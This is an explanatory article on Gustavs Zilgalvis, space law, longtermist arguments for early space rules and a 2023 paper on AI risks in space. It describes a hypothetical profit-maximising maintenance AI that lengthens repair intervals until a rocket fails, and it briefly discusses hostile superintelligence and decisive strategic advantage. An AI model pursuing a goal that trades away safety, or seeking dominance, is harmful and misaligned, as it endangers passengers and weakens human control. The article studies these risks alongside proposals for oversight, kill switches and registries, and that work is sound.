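# Gustavs Zilgalvis on long-term space governance and transformative AI

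## Who Gustavs Zilgalvis is and the questions he works on

Gustavs Zilgalvis is a policy researcher, trained in theoretical physics, who studies what artificial intelligence and activity in space mean for geopolitics and economics. In 2022 he co-founded the Center for Space Governance, a research group. Space governance refers to the laws, agreements, standards and norms that regulate what states and companies do in outer space.

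Zilgalvis connects space governance and transformative AI by asking who would control expansion into space if AI made it fast and cheap. Going to the Moon or an asteroid now takes years of engineering and a great deal of money, which gives governments time to negotiate. AI systems that could design spacecraft and run mines and factories far from Earth with hardly anyone on site would remove much of that delay. One state or company might then be using a large share of the nearby resources before the others had agreed on any rules.

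A mild version of the problem already exists. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2026) reports that private investment is transforming a field that superpower governments used to dominate. It also describes as a policy problem the US government's dependence on a handful of space companies controlled by one person. Brookings expects AI to worsen market concentration in the sector (*AI drives new opportunities and risks in space*, 2026). None of this requires AI much more advanced than what companies already use.

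### From particle physics to policy

Zilgalvis finished first in his class at the European School Brussels II and took a first-class degree in theoretical physics at University College London, according to *Class of 2025*, a set of student biographies from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, where he later studied. While at University College London, he contributed to Contur, a program that checks new particle physics theories against old data.

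Contur tests new theories of particle physics against measurements that have already been published. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, have published hundreds of measurements, most of them of processes that the established theory (the Standard Model) already covers. Those measurements also constrain theories that nobody had in mind when taking them, because a proposed new particle, if it existed, would have changed some of the measured rates. A user of Contur simulates collisions under the new theory and runs the results through Rivet, a library of preserved measurements. Contur then works out which versions of the theory the existing data rule out. *Testing new physics models with global comparisons to collider measurements* (Buckley, Butterworth and colleagues, 2021), published in SciPost Physics Core, is the manual for the first version meant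 for physicists outside the team. Six of its thirteen authors were editors. Zilgalvis is among the other seven, who are listed alphabetically, so his place at the end doesn't indicate how much he contributed. His biographies also mention research in a sister journal, SciPost Physics, without giving a title.

Zilgalvis moved into policy through a summer research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that worked on large risks to humanity and the long-run future until it closed in 2024. The fellowship was on AI governance, according to a short biography from the Freeman Spogli Institute. None of the biographies includes a date for it.

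His published biographies differ on the years after that. Both come from Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports ambitious technologies. One accompanies *The Path to Mars Governance*, the recording of a talk he gave in 2024, and describes him as a technology and security policy fellow at RAND, the American policy research organisation, where he specialised in the geopolitical and economic implications of AI. The other, on the institute's *Gustavs Zilgalvis* page, leaves out RAND and adds consulting for Google DeepMind on "Policy Development & Strategy", a scholarship at Stanford's Gordian Knot Center for National Security Innovation, and a post as an associate at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm.

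The two versions probably differ because they were written at different times. Judging by the talk, the RAND version dates from about 2024. The Lux Capital version is probably later and seems to have been revised, because the Freeman Spogli Institute calls him a "Summer Associate" at Lux, while Foresight calls him an "Associate". Neither organisation dates the DeepMind work or describes its results. In all of these texts, he is still a candidate for Stanford's master's degree in international policy, in a class due to graduate in 2025, so they are probably out of date and don't show what post he holds in late 2026.

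His most recent known work is about where to land capsules returning from orbit. Companies that make goods in orbit have to bring them back to Earth, and American startups struggle to get access to the military ranges where a capsule can safely land. Zilgalvis and three fellow students, Samara Nassor, Helen Phillips and Joe Wishart, worked on this problem for their final project at Stanford. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *MIP's 2025 Capstone Projects Tackle Global Challenges*, a newly ratified agreement between the United States and Australia allows American launch companies to carry out re-entries in Australia, and the students wanted to help build the capacity to receive them. The Australian Space Agency sponsored the project together with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military.

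The team went to Adelaide, Melbourne and Sydney to meet regulators, range operators and space startups. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Globe Trotting MIP Students Aim for Policy Impact* describes Australia as "poised to be the global leader in reentries from space", citing its sparse population, light air traffic, smooth licensing and political stability. That enthusiasm should be treated with some caution, because an Australian agency was paying for part of the project, or at least lending its name to it. The project shows Zilgalvis working on ordinary questions of space governance, such as licences and landing sites, that hardly involve AI.

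### His public works

Five of Zilgalvis's works are known by title. He announced the Center for Space Governance on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, as one of its founders, and was the only speaker in the 2024 talk on Mars. The other three are joint works. The Contur manual of 2021 lists him as one of thirteen authors. *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence* (Richards, Cernev and colleagues, 2023) lists him fourth of five. *From Orbit to Outback* (Wishart, Zilgavis and colleagues, 2025), the report by the four Stanford students, lists him second, with his name misspelt by the publisher. The joint works don't identify which parts were his.

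### What space law forbids, and what it leaves open

The basic rules come from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. More than 110 states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China.

Article II bars states from claiming sovereignty over outer space or any celestial body, whether by declaration, use, occupation or "by any other means". Planting a flag on the Moon gives a state no title to the ground beneath it, and neither would keeping a base there for fifty years. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them, so a government cannot send a private firm to do what the treaty forbids and then disown it. Other articles ban nuclear weapons from orbit and reserve the Moon for peaceful purposes. States must also act with due regard for one another's interests, and consult first if an activity might seriously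 interfere with another state's activities.

The treaty's enforcement is weak because it set up no court or agency of its own and any party may leave on a year's notice. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports concern that nations might ignore the ban on claiming lunar territory.

Even full compliance would leave a large question open, because the treaty has no provision on mining. If a company digs ice out of a lunar crater, splits the water into hydrogen and oxygen, and sells them as rocket fuel, it is unclear whether the company ever owned the ice.

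Those who think the Outer Space Treaty lets companies own the resources they extract read Article II as a rule about territory. They compare space to the high seas, which no state may own although anyone may keep the fish they catch there. They also cite Article I, which leaves all states free to use outer space, and note that other states did not object when the United States and the Soviet Union brought lunar rock home and treated it as theirs. Opponents find this reading hard to reconcile with Article II's words "by any other means". They argue that a ban on owning territory means little if a company may remove the material it is made of. They add that Article I also requires the use of space to benefit all countries, and that a few hundred kilograms of scientific samples are a weak precedent for an industry. The text supports either reading, and no international court has ruled on it.

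States tried to settle the matter in 1979 with the Moon Agreement, which declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and commits its parties to create an international regime once mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty states are parties, and the United States, Russia and China never joined.

National legislatures passed their own laws instead. A 2015 United States law entitles American citizens to own and sell resources they extract from asteroids and elsewhere in space, and states that granting this right is not a claim of sovereignty. Luxembourg passed a law on space resources in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. These laws give investors some certainty, but only within each country's legal system. A firm with valid title under American law has no assurance that a Chinese court would recognise it, and the American law does not stop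 a foreign rival from digging in the same crater.

The Artemis Accords partly align these national positions. The United States and seven partners signed them in October 2020 as principles for civil exploration of the Moon, Mars and other bodies, and more than fifty states have now signed. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", which is the first of the two readings above. The Accords also provide for safety zones around operations, where others should give notice and coordinate before approaching. They describe these zones as temporary and base them on the treaty's duty to avoid harmful interference. Critics reply that the best sites, such as those near the lunar south pole with both ice and long hours of sunlight, are few and small, and that a safety zone around a permanent mine is hard to distinguish from a property claim.

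The Accords are a political commitment and are not legally binding. China and Russia have not signed them and lead a lunar base programme of their own. State practice has clearly moved toward letting miners keep what they dig up. States still have not agreed how to decide who may dig where, how much anyone may take, or whether latecomers are owed a share.

### Transformative AI, longtermism and lock-in

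States have been able to tolerate this gap because nobody yet mines in space on a commercial scale. The argument for closing it early depends partly on how fast AI could change that.

Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a similar definition in 2016. It classifies a system by its effects, not by how intelligent or humanlike it is. The consequences for expansion into space depend largely on whether those effects extend to physical work. Better software shortens the time needed to design a mining robot, but people or machines still have to build, launch and repair it.

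An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, so that capabilities rise very fast. The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic loop in 1965, in which a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Progress accelerates if the first effect is stronger, and otherwise the surge fades. Limited computing power, or experiments that cannot go any faster, might slow progress in either case.

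The timing matters for space because treaties take years to negotiate and bring into force. States took from 1973 to 1982 to negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which also had to deal with mining in a place no state owns, and it came into force only in 1994. If an intelligence explosion made space industry a working business within a few years, a negotiation that began when the need became obvious would probably finish too late.

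Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill defends it on the grounds that future people count morally, that there could be vast numbers of them, and that people alive now can affect how their lives go. Space matters to this view because most of the people who ever live might live somewhere other than Earth. Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2003 that even a small reduction in the risk of losing that future altogether is worth more than a long head start in settling space. Critics of longtermism mostly dispute MacAskill's last claim, because they doubt that anyone can foresee the effects of a present-day choice over centuries. They also worry that the interests of enormous hypothetical populations will crowd out those of people who exist. Zilgalvis has worked and published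 in places where longtermism has many adherents, but that does not show that he accepts every part of it. The case for early rules in space does not require the full doctrine either, because a scramble for lunar ice could cause plenty of trouble within the lifetimes of people now living.

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a distribution of resources or power, that becomes very hard to reverse. It comes in degrees, and space already has a weak example. Communications satellites that must stay above one spot on Earth need places in a single ring above the equator, and international practice has largely assigned those places to whoever filed for them first. Eight equatorial countries protested in 1976 by claiming the stretches of the ring above their own territory, but the spacefaring states ignored them. The early users kept much of their advantage, though satellites wear out, and states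 can renegotiate the rules and have since set some capacity aside for latecomers. A lasting lock-in would require something stronger, such as a holder so far ahead that the others had nothing left to bargain with.

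## The Center for Space Governance and the case for early rules

On 10 July 2022, Kaleagasi and Zilgalvis posted *Announcing the Center for Space Governance* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion board of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The four-paragraph announcement is Zilgalvis's only known post or comment there. His co-founder, Bartu Kaleagasi, studied law at University College London and international affairs at Columbia University, and has worked for the European Space Agency and the venture capital firm Seraphim Space, according to Foresight Institute's *Bartu Kaleagasi*.

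The founders wanted to "define and map the field of space governance" and to advance solutions to the largest problems and opportunities of humanity's future in space. They planned to spend the following months on a research agenda about long-term implications, building on a "problem profile" that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, had recently published. They thanked its author, Fin Moorhouse, for bringing together a first group of people in effective altruism who cared about space, several of whom had joined the Center. They also invited people of any background to apply as research fellows or affiliates from August to October, and asked for supporters and advisers. When a reader asked about the core team, Kaleagasi said the two founders were leading the Center and still bringing in its first members.

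The announcement takes no position on any treaty or dispute and doesn't mention AI. Moorhouse's profile contains the fullest statement of the reasoning the announcement refers to, though the founders could build on the profile without accepting all of it.

### Moorhouse's argument

Moorhouse wrote 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* for people deciding which of the world's problems to work on. He was at the Future of Humanity Institute at the time, and Kaleagasi was one of the people who advised him. The current version has figures from 2025, so it differs somewhat from the one available to the Center's founders.

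Moorhouse begins by noting that the Earth will probably become uninhabitable within about a billion years, while stars will be able to support life for at least tens of thousands of times longer. He knows of no law of physics or cost that would rule out spreading very far, so almost everyone who lives in the future might eventually live away from Earth. Launching a kilogram cost roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle and now costs less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. He doesn't assume that a future in space would be good. Weapons might favour the attacker, people under a bad regime might have nowhere to escape to, and great distances would weaken the pressure to get along with neighbours.

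Moorhouse points out that the subject is urgent only if rules written in the next few decades affect how people govern space much later. He describes two ways they might. If settlement is gradual, taking a century or more, early agreements could work like a country's founding constitution. The United States has kept its constitution while its population grew more than a hundredfold. Settlement could also be sudden. A small, very fast probe might carry the plans for a settlement, build it from local material on arrival, and then build more probes. Many such probes launched at once might reach most of the places anyone will ever settle, spreading the values and institutions their senders had chosen. Moorhouse thinks sudden settlement is most likely if advanced AI greatly speeds up technology. As a precaution, he suggests agreements that uncrewed craft must be able to respond to messages from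 Earth after launch, so that a later consensus could still change their course.

The comparison with the United States is weak evidence because, as Moorhouse warns in a note, most constitutions don't last nearly as long as the US one. He adds that readers should start out very sceptical of a "space constitution" written today. The Outer Space Treaty is probably a better example. States agreed on it before anyone had walked on the Moon, and nearly sixty years later governments still argue about mining in terms of its Article II, which also shows that a gap in an early text can last as long as the text does.

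The last part of the case is that hardly anyone works on this. Moorhouse estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, but that fewer than five of them study it from a longtermist perspective, perhaps the equivalent of one full-time person. Jordan Stone, a researcher in the field, has put the total at the equivalent of about three full-time people, among the ten to fifteen usually listed as involved. With so few people, one more researcher could noticeably change what the field studies, though it is much less clear that they could change what governments do.

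Moorhouse suggests that states may find it easier to agree about the very distant future than about the next decade. A government loses little by giving up a claim to other star systems, and can show goodwill by doing so. But a promise made with so little at stake is also weak, and might not hold once the star systems were within reach and the claim was valuable.

### Doubts about whether early work can help

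80,000 Hours recommends the problem only "sometimes" and places it below its top priorities. Moorhouse gives several reasons for hesitating.

Zilgalvis considers the danger that later decisions might override the early ones. The further away serious settlement is, the more governments, wars and treaties will come in between, and the less will remain of anything agreed now. He also considers the opposite danger, that early rules would last and turn out to be bad. People may understand the subject far better in fifty years, and an agreement made too soon could keep them from using what they had learned.

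These two worries partly offset each other, since a rule does little lasting harm if later governments discard it and is worth getting right if it lasts. Together they are reasons to prefer agreements that are easy to amend, and to prefer research over campaigning for a particular law. Moorhouse says the danger of premature rules applies much less to cautious, exploratory research.

A more practical difficulty is that powerful states and companies lead the negotiations and mostly follow interests they already have. Even a diplomat with a seat on the right UN committee may find that politics elsewhere has settled the outcome. Moorhouse's counterexample is Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister who in 1958 proposed to the World Health Assembly that countries eradicate smallpox worldwide. He persuaded the other members, and the disease was gone by 1977. The story is encouraging, but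 several governments and companies stand to gain from lunar ice, and no government had a similar interest in keeping smallpox.

Moorhouse's case for arms control depends less on the far future than the rest of his argument. Militaries rely on satellites to detect missile launches. A country that suddenly lost those satellites would be far less certain whether it was under attack, and might escalate by mistake. An agreement not to target them would be useful even if nobody ever settled space. Moorhouse also thinks states can control a weapon more easily before anyone has built or tested it.

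### Whether AI would make early rules obsolete

AI is the hardest problem for the argument, and Moorhouse raises it himself. Settling space widely looks very difficult without the automated engineering that transformative AI would make possible, so transformative AI will probably come first. By the time settlement happens, the political order may have changed, and early space rules may no longer be in force. He concedes that if this is right, people might do more good by working on AI instead.

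The same doubt came up two months after the Center's launch, when *Announcing the Space Futures Initiative* (Ezell, Chang and Willner, 2022) introduced a group with similar aims for students and academics. In a comment, a reader whom Carson Ezell addresses as Chris welcomed the initiative but doubted that space governance could become truly important before the arrival of AGI, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

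Chris's objection can go further. If researchers build an aligned superintelligence, meaning a system that is far more capable than people at nearly everything and reliably does what they want, it could presumably draft better rules for space than any diplomat and might also find a way to get states to accept them. If researchers instead build a superintelligence that is hostile to people, no treaty will help. Rules written today therefore seem to matter little in either case.

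Ezell conceded much of this in reply to Chris, agreeing that specific regulations written before AGI would quite probably not matter much, especially in the worst cases. But Ezell expected the values of the leading space actors to become very important, and some parts of the governance framework to survive. Ezell didn't explain in the reply why they would survive, but one plausible reason is that even an aligned system has to get its aims from somebody. A government used to treating space as open to every country would probably ask such a system for different plans than one that treats space as a prize. Ezell also hoped that space could be a testing ground for ways of governing AI, because governing space and governing AI may both require large changes to existing institutions.

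Stone rejects the assumption that AI must either cause catastrophe or solve everything. An AI system might be loyal to one company or state. Several systems might pursue competing goals, or one might be excellent at building robots and poor at diplomacy. Leaders might ignore good advice. In any of these cases, industry in space could grow very fast while politics stayed about as difficult as it is now. Stone adds that some early developments would limit later choices even if AI took over much of the work of governing. Somebody would already hold the lunar poles and the fuel depots, and militaries would already have placed their sensors and interceptors. New institutions would also have to start from whatever arrangements for cooperation existed when AGI arrived.

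The strength of this reply depends on timing. If AGI arrives before anyone has built much beyond Earth orbit, there will be few mines or depots to control. Stone recognises that the disagreement may depend on this, and argues that present work on space governance matters more if an intelligence explosion comes closer to 2060 than to 2030. By 2060 a large mining industry might exist, and its owners could have a first-mover advantage. Slower AI progress would also give states time to finish negotiating. Progress in AI through 2026 makes the later date look less likely, which weakens this part of Stone's case.

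Another possible objection to Stone's reply is that it gives no particular reason to start with space. If AI froze the ownership of asteroids, it would presumably freeze armies, borders and fortunes on Earth too, and those look like larger problems. The best answer is probably that hardly anyone owns anything in space yet. Governments could still agree on shares before there are owners to object, whereas any redistribution on Earth means taking something from its present holders. That makes space an easier problem to deal with early, even if it is a smaller one.

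The objection seems strong against detailed rulebooks, such as a legal code for towns on Mars. It is weaker against a few general commitments among the states most likely to control advanced AI, since those states would still have to decide whether to keep them. None of these replies comes from Zilgalvis.

### What the Center has done

The Center's best-documented project concerned a national space law for Latvia. According to Latvia Space's *The Center for Space Governance to Develop a Study*, the Center agreed to help develop the law with Latvia's Ministry of Economics, its Ministry of Education and Science, and the State Chancellery's Innovation Laboratory, a government office for new policy-making methods. The Center would write case studies of space law in selected countries and recommend what Latvia should adopt. The notice is undated but presumably came out after the Center's launch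 in July 2022.

Even a country without rockets can use such a law, because a state that joins the Outer Space Treaty is responsible for what its companies do in space. It needs some way to license a local firm's satellite and to settle who pays if the satellite damages something. The Latvian notice also described the hope that the partnership would support investment and the growth of the national space industry, and serve as a model for the Baltic region and the European Union.

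Moorhouse gives some reason to take small countries seriously, noting that Luxembourg intended its law on space resources as a precedent for the rest of the world. He also asks whether countries might compete to offer companies the loosest rules, as some do with ship registration. A law designed to attract investment could add to that problem. Much would depend on what the Center recommended.

No published study or Latvian law is known to have resulted from the agreement. Some of the work may since have moved to the European level. In ResearchLatvia's *The Ministry of Education and Science Invites Institutions and Companies to Express Their Views on the EU Space Act* (2025), one of the Center's partner ministries asked for comments on proposed common European rules, which could cover part of what a national law would have regulated.

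Both founders are also listed as presenters at Foresight Institute's *2024 Space Futures & Governance*, a workshop at the Chabot Space Center in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its suggested topics ranged from orbital debris to a sovereign wealth fund for the Moon. Zilgalvis gave a talk, *The Path to Mars Governance*, at Foresight's Vision Weekend Europe 2024.

It is unclear whether the Center is still active. Foresight Institute described Kaleagasi as a founding director in a biography for its 2025 fellowship, and its page on Zilgalvis gives him the same title, but founders can keep that title after an organisation becomes inactive. 80,000 Hours still lists the Center among think tanks where readers might look for work.

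Stone, however, has described Forethought, a research group that has published work by Moorhouse, as the main hub for longtermist work on space. In an undated post in *JordanStone's quick takes*, Stone announced that a new longtermist space organisation was forming out of Forethought, with Chase Hamilton as co-founder. They planned to study subjects including data centres in orbit and military activity beyond Earth orbit, and to build closer ties with people already working in space law and policy. One reader replied that a longtermist organisation for space governance was "sorely needed", which suggests that the Center no longer fills this role, or that few people know it does.

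## The 2023 paper on the uses and risks of AI in space

Zilgalvis's main publication on AI in space is an article he wrote with Kaleagasi, his co-founder at the Center, and three researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk: Catherine Richards, Tom Cernev and Asaf Tzachor. It appeared in Frontiers in Space Technologies in June 2023 as a "Perspective", a format for short arguments, so it contains no experiment or new data. The five authors state that each made a substantial contribution and approved the article for publication.

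### The three space economies

Richards and colleagues divide activity in space into three "economies", according to where the equipment is and whom it serves.

The Earth-for-space economy consists of equipment on the ground for observing or reaching space, such as telescopes and launch pads. Astronomers in this area use AI to look for planets around other stars. A planet that passes in front of its star blocks a little of the light, so the star's brightness dips at regular intervals. Researchers have trained machine-learning models on many records of stars' brightness, and some of these models find planets better than people do.

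The space-for-Earth economy consists of equipment in space that serves people on the ground, mostly satellites for communications, navigation and weather. About 36,500 pieces of debris larger than ten centimetres were in orbit when the paper was written. Machine learning can help satellites plan manoeuvres to avoid them.

The space-for-space economy, which serves people and machines already away from Earth, hardly exists yet. One early example is NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars, whose AEGIS software picks out rocks and points a laser instrument at them to analyze their composition. A radio signal takes about three to twenty-two minutes to reach Mars, so the rover would lose a lot of time if it waited for people to choose every rock. Scientists on Earth still set which kinds of rock AEGIS should prefer, but Richards and colleagues expect later systems to need much less direction. They describe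 "artificial astronauts", which could be humanoid robots or cybernetically enhanced humans, running mines on asteroids and moons without supervision.

*Space AI*, a 2025 survey, instead groups the uses of AI by location (Earth, orbit, deep space and other planets). The 2023 paper's categories are less tidy, but they show more directly who depends on a system and would suffer if it failed.

Richards and colleagues use the term "AI" very broadly. One of their examples is the Parker Solar Probe, which keeps its heat shield facing the Sun without instructions from Earth. The probe is probably closer to an autopilot than to a system that learns from data. The difference matters for safety because engineers can read and check handwritten rules, while a trained model may behave in ways that nobody intended or can easily explain.

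### How AI in space could cause harm

The paper groups the risks under technical failure, weak governance and moral questions. Its clearest example of technical failure involves a maintenance system for rockets that carry tourists. The paper describes this example in only one sentence, but the steps are easy to infer.

Suppose a company tells a machine-learning system to schedule rocket maintenance to maximise profit, which in practice means spending less on repairs and flying more often. Replacing a worn seal costs money and takes a rocket out of service, while leaving it in place costs nothing on almost every flight. Fatal failures are so rare that the company's records may not contain any, so the system has little evidence of what a worn seal can do. It lengthens the time between replacements, and each uneventful flight seems to confirm that this was safe. Eventually a seal fails with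 passengers on board, even though the software worked as designed, because the company gave it a goal that left out safety.

Richards and colleagues compare this with the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed, killing all seven people on board. The disaster is a good example of the pressure to keep flying, but it is less encouraging about human oversight, because managers overruled engineers who had warned the night before against launching in cold weather. A supervisor responsible for the same budget as the AI system might approve its maintenance schedule for much the same reasons.

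Testing is also harder in space. Developers can train self-driving cars on enormous amounts of data from real roads, but a spacecraft landing somewhere new has little data and usually only one attempt. The paper's most extreme case is an automated asteroid-deflection system that misjudges a threat or mishandles the deflection, causing an impact that kills large numbers of people.

They use the term "dual governance gap" to mean that AI and space activity are both developing faster than the laws that apply to them. They worry most about connected systems, where a failure or an attack can spread. Nuclear-armed states rely heavily on satellites to detect attacks and send orders. New weapons leave leaders less time to decide, which gives militaries a reason to automate parts of the process. If an automated system mistook a harmless signal for a missile launch, it could push a government toward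 retaliation before anyone found the error.

This is probably the most serious danger in the paper, though it isn't specific to space, because militaries have the same reason to automate the analysis of ground-based radar data. The paper gives no probabilities for its examples, so it is more useful as a list of things to check than as a guide to which should come first.

The paper's moral questions are more varied. Robots making a planet habitable for people might find native life there and have to choose between protecting it and finishing the job. AI trained on data from only a few societies could carry their biases into the first settlements. If AI ever became sentient, people would have to consider whether it was right to send it into harsh conditions or shut it down. The question of shutting it down complicates the paper's safety proposals, which include a kill switch.

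Richards and colleagues also want governments to prioritise funding for uses of AI that help with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals or with global catastrophic risks over more speculative projects. They recommend an "innovation principle", under which regulators would favour approaches that promote innovation while serving their other aims. They don't explain how regulators should weigh this principle against the new approval procedures they also propose.

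Gustavs Zilgalvis co-signed the paper, which recommends the principle and credits it to "Zilgalvis, 2014". The reference list gives that author as P. Zilgalvis, a different person, and the source as an article about finance and innovation in Europe.

### The proposed remedies

The authors list four levels of human oversight, from high intervention to none. For a satellite that has to avoid a piece of debris, they would work roughly like this:

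| Level | Human intervention | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-command | High | Operators choose the manoeuvre and use the AI for calculations |
| Human-in-the-loop | Medium | The AI proposes a manoeuvre and waits for approval |
| Human-on-the-loop | Low | The AI starts the manoeuvre, and an operator can stop it |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | None | The AI carries out the manoeuvre by itself |

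A new system would start under close supervision and earn more freedom by proving consistent, predictable and reliable. People would take back control when the system faced a kind of decision it had not met before, or had to choose between the mission and someone's safety. Somebody has to recognize that a decision is new, however, and if the AI has to do this, it may fail in the cases where people most need to step in.

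Richards and colleagues want at least a medium level of human intervention at all times where a mistake could kill people, as with life support or military systems. They suggest borrowing language from a US Department of Defense directive, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording is looser than their proposed limit because it doesn't specify what counts as appropriate. They also concede that oversight is no "silver bullet" once systems become complex enough.

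If supervision fails, other protections should limit the damage. A satellite whose positioning system malfunctions during a solar flare could switch to simple, cautious rules or request human guidance. After a serious security breach, operators should be able to shut down the whole system and isolate it before the problem spreads. The paper also recommends that outside parties check the data and that ethical hackers look for weaknesses.

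The paper proposes a central registry of AI systems fit for use in space, which independent auditors would check regularly. New rules would settle whether a company, a country or the whole world owns a given system, and who pays when it causes damage. The paper also suggests a role for the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, the main forum where states discuss space law, which could consult a board of AI experts. It supports agreements among smaller groups of states, such as the Artemis Accords, and standards set by industry.

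All of this would contribute to an international standard based on NASA's AI principles. *NASA Framework for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLarney, Gawdiak and colleagues, 2021) sets out six: AI should be fair; explainable and transparent; accountable; secure and safe; human-centric and beneficial to society; and scientifically and technically robust. The NASA team took the first five from Gartner, a research and consulting firm, and added the last to reflect the agency's scientific work.

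Several of the 2023 paper's remedies were already in this framework. McLarney and colleagues had called for a "living registry" of AI systems, a review board, trust that grows in stages, and a way to shut systems down safely. Richards and colleagues mainly extend these ideas to military uses and to other countries, but they also add firm limits on autonomy and raise questions of ownership and liability. The limits depart from the position of the NASA team, who wrote that humans must stay in charge given the current state of AI but that future advances might lead people to reconsider.

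The later paper is less careful than its model about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Richards and colleagues suggest that the laws could help define human oversight of lethal systems, but the NASA team had already pointed out that a robot giving a vaccination would break the first law, which forbids injuring a human, because the needle pierces the skin.

### AI as a tool or as an economic force

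Richards and colleagues treat AI mainly as a tool inside telescopes, satellites and spacecraft. They say little about transformative AI, and mention AGI only to set aside the question of whether anyone should build it. The NASA framework covers this subject more broadly. It distinguishes narrow, human-level and superhuman AI and has an appendix on longer-term issues.

The paper does come close to the larger subject when it describes self-maintaining robots that mine and manufacture in space. If such robots could also build more of themselves, production could grow very quickly without more workers or many more launches from Earth. The paper doesn't discuss how fast this might happen or who would own the output. Its proposed ownership rules cover the AI systems but not the materials those systems would extract.

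Better safety standards would not settle that question. The owner of a lunar mine could take most of the ice using robots that were all reliable, explainable and closely supervised by people. The paper's remedies are designed to prevent accidents, attacks and misuse, and would do little about a company or state that used safe machines to get far ahead of everyone else.

### What has happened since 2023

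NASA has adopted more of the oversight measures that the paper recommends, largely in response to instructions from the White House budget office. In its compliance plan, NASA (2024) described a new AI strategy board, chaired by the agency's deputy administrator, and a registry to track each use of AI from development to retirement. Teams would need an independent review to get an exemption from the safety requirements. The agency could order people to stop using a system that broke the rules, but regarded this as a last resort. The 2021 framework was still on NASA's AI ethics page in April 2026.

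The registry falls short of the one in the paper because NASA runs it for its own use, and a system's users make the first judgment about whether it affects safety. But it has made more of the agency's work visible. NASA disclosed 425 uses of AI for 2025, up from 18 the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A spokeswoman attributed the increase to reporting changes that added research projects the agency had previously left out.

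Only one of the 425 counts as "high-impact", the category that requires extra safeguards. NASA explained that most of its AI is still in research because the standards for human spaceflight are so strict. This suggests that the paper's deadliest examples are still some way off, at least at NASA. But the federal inventory leaves out the Defense Department, and it wouldn't show how a private company decides when to service its rockets. The high-impact category also covers AI only when it is a principal basis for a decision or action, so a system that advises a person may not require the extra safeguards even if the person nearly always follows its advice.

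The International Institute of Space Law's *Final Report of the Working Group on Legal Aspects of AI* (2025) finds that the existing treaties on who pays for damage still work reasonably well when a spacecraft uses AI. A victim can claim from any "launching state", meaning a state that launched the object, paid for the launch, or provided the territory or facility. The institute recommends treating AI software as part of the "space object" so that these rules clearly cover it.

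That would still leave a problem with collisions in orbit. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state pays for damage on the ground whether or not anyone was at fault, but it pays for damage to another spacecraft only if the state, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. Fault may be very hard to prove when an AI system chose a manoeuvre that no operator expected. IISL suggests adapting the rules for aviation and shipping, with strict liability for operators, compulsory insurance and an international fund for damage beyond what the insurance covers.

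The UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) has proposed a standard close to the one Zilgalvis and his co-authors wanted. *Ensuring Responsible AI in Space and Earth Observation* (2025) asks states to consider an international code of practice with human oversight, explanations in proportion to the risk, and guaranteed fail-safes. UNOOSA wants a person in the loop where communication is quick, and a person on the loop, with strong safeguards, for missions in deep space. This is more practical than the 2023 paper's fixed minimum, because a controller on Earth can't approve an urgent decision near Mars in time. A crew on board could, but some craft are uncrewed. The brief covers only civilian uses, so it leaves out the military systems that Zilgalvis and his co-authors particularly wanted to include.

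States have not formally taken up the proposal. IISL presented its findings to the UN space committee's Legal Subcommittee in May 2025 and called for a working group on AI. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2025) lists seventeen agenda items for the committee's session that summer, none specifically about AI. When the subcommittee met again in April 2026, it had working groups on the space treaties and on space resources but none on AI, according to UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026).

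The committee is struggling with its existing work. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) describes a June 2026 session that ended without an agreed report, and so without an agreed agenda for 2027. All 110 member states have to consent to every decision, and delegations could not agree on whether to use the term "developing countries". A shortage of money at the UN had also cut the session by a day. The committee looks unlikely to produce a binding agreement on AI in space soon, and voluntary standards are probably a better prospect.

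Other parts of the UN deal with military AI. *Visionary Versus Reactionary* (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, 2025), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines AI and space security through cases such as collision avoidance and interference with satellite navigation. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) gathers governments' views on military AI more generally.

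The talks on autonomous weapons have a more specific goal. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations meeting record. That wording leaves open whether the agreement would be legally binding. The group was due to report to a 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the talks take place.

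## How AI-driven space expansion could concentrate power

Even if machines in space are safe and well supervised, there is still the question of who gets the energy and materials they collect. Zilgalvis's known public work raises this issue but does not set out the argument that fast expansion could concentrate power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper for Forethought, gives the fullest version of that argument.

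Two terms recur in this literature. A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain for whoever starts first, in this case by using resources beyond Earth. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. The worry is that very fast growth could turn a modest head start into dominance.

### From automated labour to a lasting lead

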